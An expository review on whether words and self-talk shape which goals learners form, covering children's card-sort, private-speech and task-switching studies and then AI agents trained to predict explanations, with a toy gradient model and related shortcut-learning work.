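For comparison, 7 of 18 children switched without any memory game in an earlier study, *Enhancing the Executive Functions of 3-Year-Olds in the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (Perone, Molitor and colleagues, 2015). In the last experiment, the children practised with reds and oranges and then sorted blues and greens, so they carried over attention to colour in general rather than to particular colours.

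The three results are consistent with the model, but they make the word look less important. In the 2015 study, another group of children heard the word "shape" throughout a single game with shapes that were hard to tell apart. Only 8 of 18 switched, hardly more than without a game. So hearing the word was not enough, and the colour experiments show that it was not necessary. No group played with the clearly different shapes without hearing "shape", so we can't tell from the first experiment whether the word contributed anything.

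In the model, seeing many colours activates the unit for the word "colour" even when nobody says it, and that unit then boosts the whole colour field. This would explain why practice with red and orange helps with blue and green. The mechanism is plausible, but the children's choices alone can't show whether practice works this way or directs attention to colour without involving a word.

The comparison group is also a weakness. In all three experiments it was the same 18 children, who came from an earlier study and were on average one to two months younger. That difference can matter at this age, since Lazar found that scores rose with age even among children whose ages at testing differed by no more than about two weeks.

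### "This shape goes here"

If connections between words and features matter, a word that a child knows less well should have less effect. Buss and Nikam (2020), in *Not all labels develop equally*, tested this with 48 children aged about four and a half, who would normally find the switch easy. Half heard the usual instructions, which name both the game and its features ("stars go here, but circles go there"). The other half heard only the general word ("this shape goes here, but this shape goes there") while the experimenter pointed to the boxes. Each combination of instruction and order had 12 children.

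| Second game | Switched after hearing "stars" or "blue ones" | Switched after hearing only "this shape" or "this colour" |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Shape | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The word "colour" was enough by itself, but "shape" was not. Buss and Nikam link this to how often children hear each word. In a large collection of recorded conversations, adults talking to children said "colour" 1,009 times and "shape" 128 times. Nested rules don't obviously explain this difference, since both games have the same rules at the same depth.

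A child with a weak grasp of "shape" may hear "this shape goes here" as only "this one goes here". The pointing doesn't help, because the picture above the box has both a shape and a colour. Nearly all the children managed with the same instruction when shape was the first rule, but they had no rival rule then, and the experimenter also sorted two cards to show them how, so the instruction may have worked because of the demonstration. The phrase "get the coin" would have the same problem in CoinRun, because a word can help a learner tell two goals apart only if the learner already connects it with one of them.

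Buss and Nikam did not test whether the children understood the words, and the striking result comes from only 24 children. Another explanation they consider is that the brain may process shape differently from colour, which would make shape harder to switch to and might also be why people talk about shape less.

### Whether words do more than direct attention

Most of these results fit the modest view that a label only draws a child's attention to a feature. Anything else that made the feature stand out would then work as well, and the memory game with unnamed colours suggests that other cues can. An even more modest view is that young children treat a label as one more feature of the object, like its colour. Two things with the same name would then seem more alike, even if the child hadn't grasped any rule.

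The standard card sort counts against the second view, at least as a full explanation. In the second game, the experimenter says "Here's a truck" each time a truck comes up. If the name were an extra feature that the card shared with the picture of the red truck, children should be more likely to put the card in that box. Yet most three-year-olds still put the truck with the blue star. The name helped much more when the child said it. Someone who holds the first view can reply that a child has to look at the shape to name it but can easily ignore what an adult says.

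In an experiment that Buss and Nikam describe, Doebel and Zelazo (2016) had children play games before the card sort in which the experimenter used contrasts, such as "This isn't a banana. It's different. It's an apple." These children later switched better than children who had played similar games without such language. The contrast in this example names neither colour nor shape, so the effect is harder to explain as words directing attention to one of those features. Perhaps the children learned that one way of describing a thing can replace another. The effect also appeared in a later task, when the experimenter no longer used those words.

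Relational words, which describe how things relate to each other, raise a similar problem. Miller and Marcovitch describe a 1998 experiment by Rattermann and Gentner in which three-year-olds had to find a sticker by using a relationship between two objects, such as being the same size. The children did so more often when the experimenter said that the sticker was under the "baby" or "small" animal. An animal is small only in comparison with others, so a child can't tell what the word refers to by looking at that animal alone. The word may still work by directing attention, but it would have to direct the child's attention to a comparison.

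An attention cue can still matter to goals. In Brown and Young's mazes, the features an agent had learned to value determined which object it pursued, and a child who attends to shape while sorting will sort by shape. The difference between the two views matters most after the words stop, when a word that only directed attention should lose its effect but one that changed how the child understands the task might not.

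### What lasts when the words stop

The card-sorting experiments provide little evidence about whether the effect of labels lasts after the labeling stops. The children in Kirkham and colleagues' study named every card, and nobody tested them afterwards without the naming. Perone, Plebanek and colleagues gave the card sort straight after the memory game, so they tested whether the effect carried over to a different task, but only after a few minutes.

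The best evidence that a goal persists concerns the first game's goal, which children should have dropped. In *Stuck in the moment* (Garcia and Dick, 2013), preschoolers played the usual two games and were asked a week or a month later to play the second one again. Even after a month, 70% sorted by the first game's rule, despite being told explicitly what to do. A few minutes of sorting under one instruction had created a goal that remained after the instruction ended and even after a new one was given. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the original words and how much from the sorting itself, since the children had experienced both.

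Two small studies followed children to see whether learning colour and shape words prepares them for the card sort. Lowery, Nikam and Buss (2022), in *Dimensional label learning contributes to the development of executive functions*, tested 25 children at 33 months and again at 45 months. Activity in the left frontal cortex while the children named colours and shapes at 33 months was related to how well they sorted cards at 45 months, but not to how well they did on a test of attention to positions in space, which suggests a specific link. However, their scores on the naming and comprehension tests had almost no relation to their later card sorting, with no correlation stronger than 0.13 in either direction. If learning the words made children more flexible, the children who knew them better should also have been better at switching, but they were not.

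McCraw, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function*, again found that left frontal activity during naming, this time at 30 months, predicted card-sorting performance at 54 months. They followed only 20 children and searched many measures for predictors, which raises the risk of a chance result. Neither team assigned some children to extra label training, so a third factor, such as general maturity, could explain both the early brain activity and the later flexibility.

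Schooling, as well as age and vocabulary, seems to affect whether a child follows the new words. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave the card sort to children between 3 and 18 in Britain, Bolivia, and the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola. At least 90% in every group passed the first game, so the children understood the sorting. After adjusting for age and sex, a British child's odds of switching were about 60 times those of a Kunene child who had never been to school, and about 8 times those of a Kunene child who attended a good school. Kroupin and colleagues argue that switching between arbitrary rules on request is partly a skill that children learn through school and life in schooled societies. The usual finding that children fail at three and succeed at four comes almost entirely from such societies.

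## Children who talk themselves through a task

In the card sort, three-year-olds switched more often when an experimenter asked them to name the feature themselves. Many young children also talk aloud unprompted while they work. If this private speech guides what they do, children provide some of their own language supervision.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky made the best-known case for this in the 1930s. In his account, adults first use words to direct a child's attention and actions. Children then begin to say similar things aloud to themselves. At first they only describe what they are doing, but later they speak before they act, and the words become a plan. Finally, this talk becomes silent inner speech.

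The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had described the same behaviour in 1923 and thought it had no use. Lidstone (2010), in *Private Speech and Inner Speech in Typical and Atypical Development*, reports that Piaget recorded 1,400 remarks from each of two six-year-olds at school. He classed 37% of one child's remarks and 39% of the other's as egocentric, meaning that the child did not try to adapt them to a listener. Piaget thought that young children talk this way because they have trouble taking another person's point of view, and that they stop as they learn to communicate.

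Vygotsky's observations fit his own account better. When he put obstacles in young children's way as they worked, they talked to themselves more. Older children tended to pause silently, but when he asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled the younger children's talk. Later researchers found that children also talk to themselves less when they repeat a task a few days later, which is hardly enough time to become much better at communicating. Lidstone concludes that the speech has become silent, though a child who has mastered a task may no longer need words for it.

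The changes with age also support Vygotsky. *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years* (Winsler, 2009) describes a study by Winsler and Naglieri in which 2,156 people aged 5 to 17 did the same planning task. The share who talked aloud to themselves fell from 43% at age 5 to 10% at age 17. Whispering and muttering peaked at age 9, and reports of silent speech rose from 4% to about 30%. These reports are a weak measure, since many of the teenagers who talked aloud did not mention it afterwards.

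Lidstone also describes an experiment on the first step, from an adult's words to the child's own. Winsler, Diaz and Montero (1997) asked preschoolers to work out whether two pictures shared a colour or a shape. After an experimenter successfully talked them through the task, the children talked to themselves more, and those who talked were more likely to succeed than those who stayed silent. Without that help, talking had no relation to success. Perhaps the adult had given the children something useful to say to themselves.

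### Squeezing a bulb on command

Alexander Luria, Vygotsky's student and colleague, studied whether children could use speech to control a simple movement. In *The Making of Mind*, he dates this work to the late 1940s and early 1950s. A child held a rubber bulb and had to squeeze it whenever a light came on. Young children often squeezed at the wrong time or kept squeezing. Luria reasoned that they might control their speech better than their hands, so he had them say "go!" with each squeeze. This did not help children aged two to two and a half, but it helped somewhat older children squeeze at the right moments.

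In another version, the child had to squeeze for one light and not for another. When three-year-olds said "don't squeeze" at the second light, they often squeezed anyway. Luria concluded that speaking set off the movement regardless of what the words meant, and that their meaning controlled it only a year or two later. If he was right, saying "go!" helped the younger children by marking the moment to squeeze, without necessarily teaching them anything about their goal.

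Several researchers outside the Soviet Union tried to repeat Luria's results and failed. In a 1972 review, Wozniak suggests that they used the wrong methods because they misunderstood the effect. He adds that the Soviet theory of voluntary action doesn't depend on these findings. If he is right, the theory needs other evidence to support it.

### Private speech and the Tower of London

Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private Speech on an Executive Task*, looked for such evidence using the Tower of London, a puzzle with three coloured balls on three pegs of different lengths. A child has to move one ball at a time until the arrangement matches a model. Requiring more moves makes the puzzle harder without changing how it looks. The researchers gave four puzzles, which needed two, three, four and five moves, to 46 children aged 5 and 6, and gave them four more a week later. An experimenter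 sat nearby and told the children they could talk aloud if they liked.

About nine in ten children talked to themselves at least once, and they did so most on puzzles of medium difficulty. Fernyhough and Fradley had predicted this because they thought that easy puzzles need no spoken guidance and that guidance doesn't help with puzzles that are far too hard. But the children also talked to the experimenter most on the medium puzzles, so the pattern was not specific to private speech.

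The researchers then looked at whether children who talked to themselves more did better, after adjusting for age and for how much each child talked to the experimenter. Children who made more audible remarks about the task per minute tended to finish sooner (r = −0.38). Those who whispered or muttered more tended to score higher for solving puzzles in the fewest moves (r = 0.34). Each correlation accounts for less than 15% of the differences between children. The correlations between either kind of speech and performance a week later were all close to zero.

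The link between talking and speed may partly result from how Fernyhough and Fradley measured talking. They divided the number of remarks by the time spent on the puzzles. If two children each make four remarks, and one finishes in one minute and the other in two, the faster child has twice the rate of speech. Faster children will therefore tend to have higher rates even if talking doesn't help them.

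Their figures for individual puzzles in the first session suggest the opposite. The table below counts a puzzle as solved if the child used the fewest possible moves and broke no rules. It leaves out the few children who spoke only to the experimenter or about something else.

| Puzzle | Solved by children who talked to themselves about it | Solved by children who stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves | 8 of 12 | 30 of 31 |
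| Three moves | 20 of 26 | 13 of 14 |
| Four moves | 20 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| Five moves | 12 of 25 | 12 of 20 |

At every level, the silent children did better than those who talked, but this doesn't mean that talking hurt. A child who is struggling has more reason to talk and, because the puzzle takes longer, more time to do it. Talking could help every child who does it and still be correlated with failure, much as people who take medicine are less healthy on average than people who don't.

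Other studies have the same problem. In *Singing to the self*, Thibodeaux and Bock (2019) observed 58 children aged 4 to 8 and found that those who talked aloud more about a task tended to be worse at holding back responses. These children may have talked more because they needed the help.

Skill with words could also explain part of the link between talking and memory, which would make speech look more useful than it is. Elliott and colleagues (2021) repeated a classic picture-memory experiment in 17 laboratories and found that five- and six-year-olds who said the names of the pictures remembered more of them. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 934 of the children. Between the ages of five and seven, children who could name pictures quickly were more likely to name them without being asked, and at six and seven they also remembered more.

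### Blocking speech with the word "Monday"

To test whether speech improves performance, researchers have to change how much children can use it. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough had 30 children aged about 8 to 10 solve Tower of London puzzles while repeating the word "Monday" once a second, which makes it hard to say anything else, aloud or silently. Any second task is distracting, so the same children also solved puzzles while tapping a foot once a second, which doesn't interfere with speech.

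The children solved about as many puzzles in both conditions. But video recordings showed that they had barely planned. They made their first move after about three seconds on average and took no longer over harder puzzles.

The researchers therefore changed the procedure for another 30 children. Each child had to plan the solution mentally, say how many moves it needed, and then carry it out. The children repeated "Monday" or tapped only while planning. They solved fewer puzzles when they had repeated "Monday" than when they had tapped (F(1,29) = 10.55, p = 0.003). The condition explained about 27% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared). The loss was similar on easy and hard puzzles.

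One objection is that saying "Monday" may just be harder than tapping. The children made mistakes in saying it on 20% of the puzzles, compared with 9% for tapping. But they also made more mistakes with "Monday" in the first experiment, where their puzzle solving did not suffer. Extra effort could explain the second result only if planning is especially easy to disturb.

Lidstone also predicted that children who normally talked to themselves a lot would show a larger drop in performance when they couldn't. This held for four-move puzzles (r = 0.47), but the correlations for the other three levels were not reliable. That pattern is partly expected, because the prediction was for puzzles of medium difficulty, but the support is still only one reliable correlation out of four, in a sample of 29 children.

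The changed procedure also gave the children more to remember, since they had to keep a sequence of moves in mind before making any of them. Inner speech may have helped them find the moves, remember them, or both. They can't have needed it to remember the goal, because the model stood in front of them throughout.

### Naming the next task

People have to remember the goal in task switching, where they alternate between two simple tasks with no reminder of which comes next. They respond more slowly than when they do one task throughout, a difference psychologists call the mixing cost. Winsler reports that adults find switching much harder when an irrelevant spoken task blocks their inner speech, which suggests that they use inner speech to retrieve the next goal.

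In *Verbal self-instructions in task switching* (2008), Kray, Eber and Karbach had children, younger adults and older adults switch between tasks while either naming the next task aloud, saying irrelevant words or saying nothing. Naming the task substantially reduced the mixing cost, while saying irrelevant words increased it, so the act of speaking can't explain the benefit. Naming also narrowed the differences between age groups.

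In a follow-up, *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations*, Kray, Gaspard and colleagues (2013) tested 89 children aged 8 to 13. In one task, the children decided whether a picture showed a dog or a car, and in the other, whether it was blue or orange. They switched tasks every two trials. For half of the session they said "picture" or "colour" before each trial, and for the other half they worked silently.

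| Order of the two halves | Mixing cost when silent | Mixing cost when naming |
|---|---|---|
| Silent first, then naming | 264 milliseconds | 166 milliseconds |
| Naming first, then silent | 204 milliseconds | 210 milliseconds |

These are simple averages over the four groups of children in each row. Naming had a large effect among children who worked silently first (partial eta squared of 0.42) but none among those who named first. Kray and colleagues conclude that naming helps only after some practice, because until then children have too many instructions to remember.

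The figures also fit a simpler explanation. All the children had more practice by the second half. Suppose naming reduces the cost by 46 milliseconds and practice reduces it by 52. Children who named second would get both benefits in the second half, a drop of 98 milliseconds. Children who named first would get one benefit in each half, so their cost would barely change between halves, as in the table. If so, naming helps from the start, but only about half as much as the first row suggests. When Kray and colleagues analysed both orders together, the partial eta squared for naming was 0.07.

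The children also made more mistakes in the mixed blocks when they named the tasks. Among the older children who had started silently, the error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.8%. Some of the gain in speed may therefore have come from less careful responses.

Even so, the word seems to have helped the children remember the goal. In the group that worked silently first, naming made no difference when the children did only one task throughout. It helped more when all the pictures appeared in the same place than when a picture's position showed which task to do. This pattern is what we would expect if the word served as a reminder, since a reminder is most useful when children might forget the goal and have no other cue.

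### Keeping a goal and forming one

The experiments with naming and blocking support the claim that speech keeps a known goal active. They do not test the stronger claim that speech changes which goal a child forms, because in both cases an adult had set the goal before the child began to speak. Kray and colleagues told the children what the two tasks were and their order, and Lidstone's children could see the arrangement they had to copy.

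Blocking speech may have made it harder for children to form smaller goals. A child might say "first get the red one out of the way" and then work toward that for a few moves. This explanation would fit Vygotsky's view that speech lets children form intentions about the future instead of reacting to what is in front of them. But Lidstone's results fit equally well if children find the steps without words and use speech only to remember them.

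What children say also depends on their age. In *Developmental changes in switching between mental task sets*, Karbach and Kray (2007) asked five- and nine-year-olds to think aloud as they switched between tasks. Both groups mainly named their responses, but the five-year-olds more often described what they saw, while the nine-year-olds used speech to keep the current task in mind. Younger children, who have the most trouble with goals, may therefore be less likely to say the words that would help.

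To test the stronger claim, an experimenter would need ambiguous training. Children might learn to collect yellow stars from a set in which everything else is neither yellow nor a star. Some would say "yellow" each time and others "star", and all of them would then choose silently between a yellow circle and a red star. The experimenter would have to assign the words, because a child who chose to say "star" might only be reporting a goal that had already formed. The same problem arises with artificial agents that write their own text. None of the private-speech experiments described here has this design.

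### How long self-instruction lasts

Kray and colleagues' data offer a hint about what happens when children stop naming the tasks. Those who named them first and then worked silently did not improve in the second half, despite their practice. If the simpler explanation above is correct, they lost the benefit of naming as soon as they stopped, and practice made up for the loss.

Longer training might turn the words into a habit. Meichenbaum and Goodman (1971), in *Training Impulsive Children to Talk to Themselves*, built a programme that closely follows Vygotsky's stages. An adult did a task while talking through it, and the child then did the same task under the adult's spoken directions. Next the child gave the directions aloud, then in a whisper, and finally in silence. The tasks became harder over four sessions. The trained children did better than untrained ones on tests of planning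 and impulsiveness, and they kept this advantage a month later. But the main comparison included only five trained children, and their behaviour in class did not measurably improve.

Later results were mixed. Anastopoulos, in *Therapeutic Component Considerations*, gave 40 impulsive eight- and nine-year-olds different combinations of the programme's parts over five half-hour sessions. The groups did not differ reliably immediately afterwards or two weeks later, even though one had received only an adult's attention. With about ten children in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large one.

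The most lasting success came from a study of only three children, in which Bornstein and Quevillon (1976) taught overactive preschool boys to give themselves short instructions such as "I sit and look". The boys spent much more time on their work, and the gains lasted 22½ weeks, according to the Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour therapists. Friedling and O'Leary (1979) tried similar training with hyperactive seven- and eight-year-olds and found no effect, but the children worked more when they also earned tokens for staying on task. According to the Behaviorist Book Club, the earlier programme had included extra visual cues and closer prompting by adults, so the boys' own words may not have produced the gains.

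These programmes may also be a poor test of Vygotsky's theory. Winsler points out that Vygotsky wrote about speech children produce spontaneously, whereas the programmes taught children a script. Children may repeat a script without using it, and researchers who study memory strategies have often seen children adopt a strategy that doesn't yet help them.

Transfer to new tasks is difficult even when the words are simple. In *How useful is executive control training* (2009), Karbach and Kray trained children and adults to switch between tasks, and some groups named the next task as they trained. Kray and colleagues report that children who learned new tasks and new labels in every session transferred less of their skill to other tasks, but adults did not. The tasks and labels changed together, so the labels alone may not explain this difference. Diamond and Ling (2020) reviewed many kinds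 of training in attention, memory and self-control, and concluded that people mostly improve at the skills they practise and tend to lose the gains after practice ends.

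## Agents trained to predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports an early direct test, on artificial agents, of whether producing a word for one feature can determine which goal a learner forms. None of the experiments on private speech tested this. The researchers chose which feature each agent had to put into words, trained it in rooms where it could find the reward by colour, shape or texture, and then tested it in rooms where the three features pointed to different objects.

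### Finding the odd one out

The agents move around a small two-dimensional room that contains four objects. In the basic task, one object differs from the others in a single respect, such as being the only green one. In every other respect the objects form pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent earns a reward of 1 for walking onto the odd one out and nothing for any other object. The pairs make the task hard, because a triangle seems unique until the agent has found the other triangle.

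Each agent has a visual encoder, a network that turns the image of the room into a list of numbers. A memory combines these numbers with earlier images and the most recent reward, then passes the result to several output networks. The policy output gives the probability of each action, the value output estimates future reward, and the explanation output produces a sentence.

During training, the simulator supplies a sentence for the agent to predict. When the agent is next to an object, the sentence is a property explanation, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses an object, the sentence is a reward explanation, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice is wrong, the reward explanation lists the features that the object shares with others.

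Predicting the sentence adds a term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × explanation loss.

The explanation loss is the sum of −log p over the words in the sentence, where p is the probability the agent gave to the correct word. A word given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word given 0.1 adds about 2.3. Lampinen and colleagues set λ to about 0.033 in most experiments, which roughly balanced the two kinds of loss early in training.

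Training an agent to predict explanations can affect its behaviour because reducing the explanation loss changes the encoder and the memory, and the policy depends on both. The agent receives no reward for a good prediction, and the predicted sentence is not an input to the policy.

Agents trained this way chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained without explanations. In a three-dimensional version, the figures were 93% and 30%, and random choice would score 25%. The agents without explanations mastered the two-dimensional task only when position was the relevant feature. They partly learned colour and barely learned shape or texture. But the reward in these tasks always determines which object is correct, so the explanations helped agents learn a goal they could in principle have learned from reward alone.

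### Separating colour, shape and texture

To make training ambiguous, Lampinen and colleagues made one object unique in colour, shape and texture, and made the other three alike. An agent would always reach the same object whether it looked for the unique colour, shape or texture. In the conflict test, one object had an unusual colour, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture, while the fourth had nothing unusual.

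Some agents trained without explanations. For the others, both kinds of explanation mentioned only one of the three dimensions. The reward was the same for all agents.

| Dimension | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents that chose by it when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

These percentages are shares of test choices, averaged over agents. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, as did some of the agents in the wordless mazes. Those trained with explanations followed the dimension the explanations had named more than 85% of the time, although they received no words during the test.

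Each condition had only three agents, trained with different random seeds, which would be too few to find a rare exception like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. But luck is unlikely to explain the main result, because the difference for texture is 71 percentage points and the standard deviation among explained agents was below 3 points in every condition.

The words in this experiment were not ambiguous in the way that "get the coin" is in CoinRun. The rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, but the combination of the three varied between episodes. The object might be a red striped triangle in one episode and a red chequered square in another, so an agent could predict the word "red" reliably only by using colour. Agents that started with no knowledge of language could therefore learn what the words referred to while they learned the task.

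An English speaker would also learn from "Correct because it is uniquely red" that colour is the reason for the reward. To the agents, "because" was just another word to predict. But to predict the whole sentence, an agent has to work out whether the object's colour is unique, which is close to what it needs for the task. Lampinen and colleagues used both kinds of explanation together here, so it isn't clear whether naming each object's colour would have been enough.

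The agents' choices in the conflict test show that their goal changed. But the researchers did not intervene on the agents' internal states, so the experiment can't show how the agents represent that goal.

### Which explanations help

Lampinen and colleagues also compared explanations with other kinds of training, using the basic task and others in which the reward determines the goal. The results therefore show what helps an agent learn, but they are only indirect evidence of what determines which goal it learns when the reward is ambiguous.

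Agents that received the explanations as input did no better than agents without explanations. When agents had to predict the explanations, also receiving them as input hindered them, presumably because they could copy the words without learning about the objects. Three-year-olds in Kirkham and colleagues' study similarly did better when they named the feature themselves, although they already knew the words. Predicting explanations may help agents more than receiving them because an agent can ignore an input it doesn't need for the reward, but ignoring a sentence it has to predict increases its loss.

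Explanations seem to help agents because they leave out most of what is in the image of the room. To test whether predicting any additional information would help, the researchers had agents reconstruct the image, which contains much more information than a short sentence. Agents that reconstructed the image without predicting explanations still performed poorly, while agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing the image did well.

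Explanations also worked best when they related to what the agent was doing. Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to the agent's actions helped in the basic task, but agents learned much more slowly from them than from sentences about the object they were next to or had just chosen.

Teaching the words through a separate task also did little for performance on the odd-one-out task. Some agents spent half of their episodes on this separate task, in which they received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better because they come up in the situations where the features matter.

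In the most demanding experiment, the relevant dimension changed from episode to episode, and the agent had to discover it. Each episode had three practice trials and a final trial worth ten times as much. No object was unique at the start of a practice trial, but the agent could use a "magic wand" to change the colour, shape or texture of one object. If it made one object's colour unique, chose that object and received a reward, it could infer that colour was the relevant dimension. The final trial was a conflict test without the wand.

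Agents trained with explanations chose correctly in 97% of final trials on the easier levels and about 90% on the harder ones. Agents without explanations did no better than chance. In this experiment, the reward explanations also named the relevant dimension, and agents could not learn the harder levels without them. Predicting explanations doesn't have to leave an agent with one fixed preference, since these agents pursued colour in one episode and shape in another, depending on what they had found out.

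*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) used the same environments as *Tell me why!* and also found that explanations were key to learning. Language models did substantially better on odd-one-out tasks when their prompts included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and they were most reliable with both.

### A model with two features

A simple model, which does not come from Lampinen and colleagues, shows how predicting a word could change the agent's choice. Let s be +1 for the rewarded object and −1 for any other. The policy receives two features of each object, colour with a value of as and shape with a value of bs. The positive numbers a and b are the strengths of the two features, and in training the features always agree. The policy gives each object a score,

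z = w₁(as) + w₂(bs),

and is more likely to choose an object with a higher score. Both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at zero.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. The rest of the calculation is the same for both weights, so every update changes w₁ and w₂ in the ratio a to b. After any amount of successful training, w₁ = ca and w₂ = cb, where c is the same positive number in both. Putting these weights into the score gives

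z = c(a² + b²)s.

Colour therefore contributes in proportion to a² and shape in proportion to b². If colour has a strength of 2 and shape a strength of 1, colour contributes four times as much.

In a conflict test, an object with a unique colour and an ordinary shape scores 4c − c = 3c. An object with a unique shape and an ordinary colour scores −3c, so the agent chooses the object with the unique colour. If learning to predict words for shapes raises the strength of shape to 3 before the policy starts to learn, the object with the unique colour scores 4c − 9c = −5c and the one with the unique shape scores 5c, so the agent chooses the object with the unique shape. Both agents choose perfectly in training and receive the same reward.

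Timing can matter. If the policy learns first, the weights are 2c for colour and c for shape. Raising the strength of shape to 3 afterwards, without training the policy further, brings shape's contribution to only 3c.

| When shape becomes stronger | Contribution of colour | Contribution of shape | Choice in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4c | c | Colour |
| Before the policy learns | 4c | 9c | Shape |
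| After the policy learns | 4c | 3c | Colour |

These figures assume plain gradient descent. Lampinen and colleagues used Adam, a training method that makes the changes to different weights more similar in size. In this model, Adam would make the two weights equal, so the contributions would be proportional to a and b. The stronger feature would still contribute more, but the timing would no longer affect which feature dominates. An agent with a deep network and a memory is far more complicated than either version of this model, and the researchers did not measure the strength of each feature inside their agents.

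There is better evidence for the basic idea that, when features are equally useful, their strength can determine which one a system relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used data sets that controlled how reliably each of two features predicted the answer and how strongly it appeared in the input. When the features were equally reliable, deep networks relied more on the stronger one. If it was strong enough, they relied on it even when it was less reliable. The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the researchers strengthened one feature by enlarging its shape.

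They found little of this bias in linear models, but the features in their experiments sometimes disagreed during training, and a linear model can use those disagreements to correct for a difference in strength. It can't do this when the features never disagree, so the result need not count against the two-feature model. Networks with nonlinear units were still biased even when the features did disagree, and the bias grew with the number of layers. Strengthening a feature may therefore affect an agent's goal even when training is not completely ambiguous.

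### Learning the words before the actions

In Lampinen and colleagues' agents, the explanation loss fell well before the agents mastered the task, so the features named in the explanations could have become stronger before the policy settled on other features.

A later experiment on robots suggests the order of training does matter in larger systems. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained models that control a robot arm to produce text about the plan, the next step and the positions of objects. When a model learned to produce the text first and then learned the actions, its performance on 90 simulated tasks improved by 5.4% over a model trained on actions alone. Learning both at once, as separate objectives, improved performance by only 1.9%. None of these models produced text while controlling the robot.

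Chen and colleagues suspect that the models trained on both at once formed a poor link between images and actions before the text improved their representations. This resembles the last row of the table. But they did not examine the learning process directly, and although they measured how well the robots did their tasks, they did not test which goal the robots would choose in a conflict.

### When naming the goal does not help

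The most recent follow-up gives a reason for caution about which words an agent predicts. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 grid-world tasks, with ten seeds per configuration. In many of the tasks, the agent has to create an object by bringing others together and is rewarded only at the end. The agent also has to predict a short description of its own state, which covers its position, goal, next subgoal, what it is carrying and whether its last action brought it closer to success. The simulator writes the description from a template, and the policy never receives it as input.

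Agents that predicted the full description did better than ordinary agents on all the medium tasks and about 40% of the hard ones, though neither kind could solve the hardest tasks. But on two medium tasks that the researchers examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal had a poor mean return of around 0.1, while agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well, even though their sentences never mentioned the goal.

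Nasir and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could tell from an agent's internal activity whether the target was visible. Predicting the full description made this easier, but predicting only the goal and subgoal did not. One possible reason is that the goal stays the same throughout a task, so an agent can learn to repeat the sentence that states it without using anything in the room. The explanations in the odd-one-out experiments changed from object to object, and an agent had to use the object's features to predict them. If this is right, predicting a sentence strengthens a feature only when the agent needs that feature to make the prediction. The tasks did not put two goals in conflict, so they can't show whether the descriptions would have changed which goal an agent preferred.

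### Explanations written by people

In all these agent experiments, a simulator that knew the correct answer generated the explanations from a few templates. People write less uniformly, and their explanations may leave out the feature that matters. Most experiments with human-written explanations are in text classification, where the results are mixed.

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) selected training examples so that an irrelevant cue always appeared with the same answer. For instance, the posts labelled offensive all mentioned a username, and the other posts never did. They trained the language model GPT-3 on 1,000 such examples, either with the answers alone or with a human-written explanation before each answer. They then tested it on examples where the cue no longer predicted the answer.

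In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cues reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points on average after ordinary training, and by 5 points after training with explanations. The improvement was smaller in the other three tasks. When the cue was the length of a post, training with explanations raised accuracy in detecting offensive posts only from 50%, which is what guessing would score, to 53%. The model trained with explanations also writes one before it answers a test question, so its answer can depend on what it has just written. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate a lasting change in how the model represents the task.

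Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models on questions where certain words happened to go with certain answers. The models gave each explanation after the answer, so it could not influence the answer during the test. This is closer to what Lampinen and colleagues did. Training with explanations made some models rely less on those words when there were few training examples, but tended to make them rely on the words more when there were many. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family.

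The content of the explanations mattered here as well. One model's accuracy on questions with misleading cues rose by about 2 percentage points when it trained on 1,000 examples with the right explanations. It fell by about 2.5 points when the researchers shuffled the explanations so they no longer matched the questions, though this estimate is imprecise. These effects are much smaller than those in the odd-one-out rooms. The cues predicted the answers only imperfectly, so ordinary training already gave the models some evidence against relying on them.

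People also give incomplete instructions. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person shows a robot a movement and says only "Stay away". A language model compares the movement with the shortest path and, because the robot's arm avoided the table, completes the instruction as "Stay away from the table". It then marks which parts of the robot's situation matter to the task. This method uses words to select features directly instead of strengthening them through a prediction task. It also shows that words and demonstrations can each resolve ambiguity in the other.

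### How long the preference might last

The odd-one-out agents had only three features to choose between, and each was visible in the image. Explanations may be less effective when a goal depends on something an agent can't easily extract from what it observes. The agents also had to learn their vocabulary from scratch, through many repetitions of similar sentences. Language models have already learned most of the words, so researchers can try to teach them values through documents that explain those values.

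The agents did not need to receive any words during the test to show their preference. But Lampinen and colleagues measured it in the last 1% of training, while the agents were still learning to predict explanations. The researchers did not continue training without the explanations to see whether the preference faded, or reward the agents for choosing by a rival feature.

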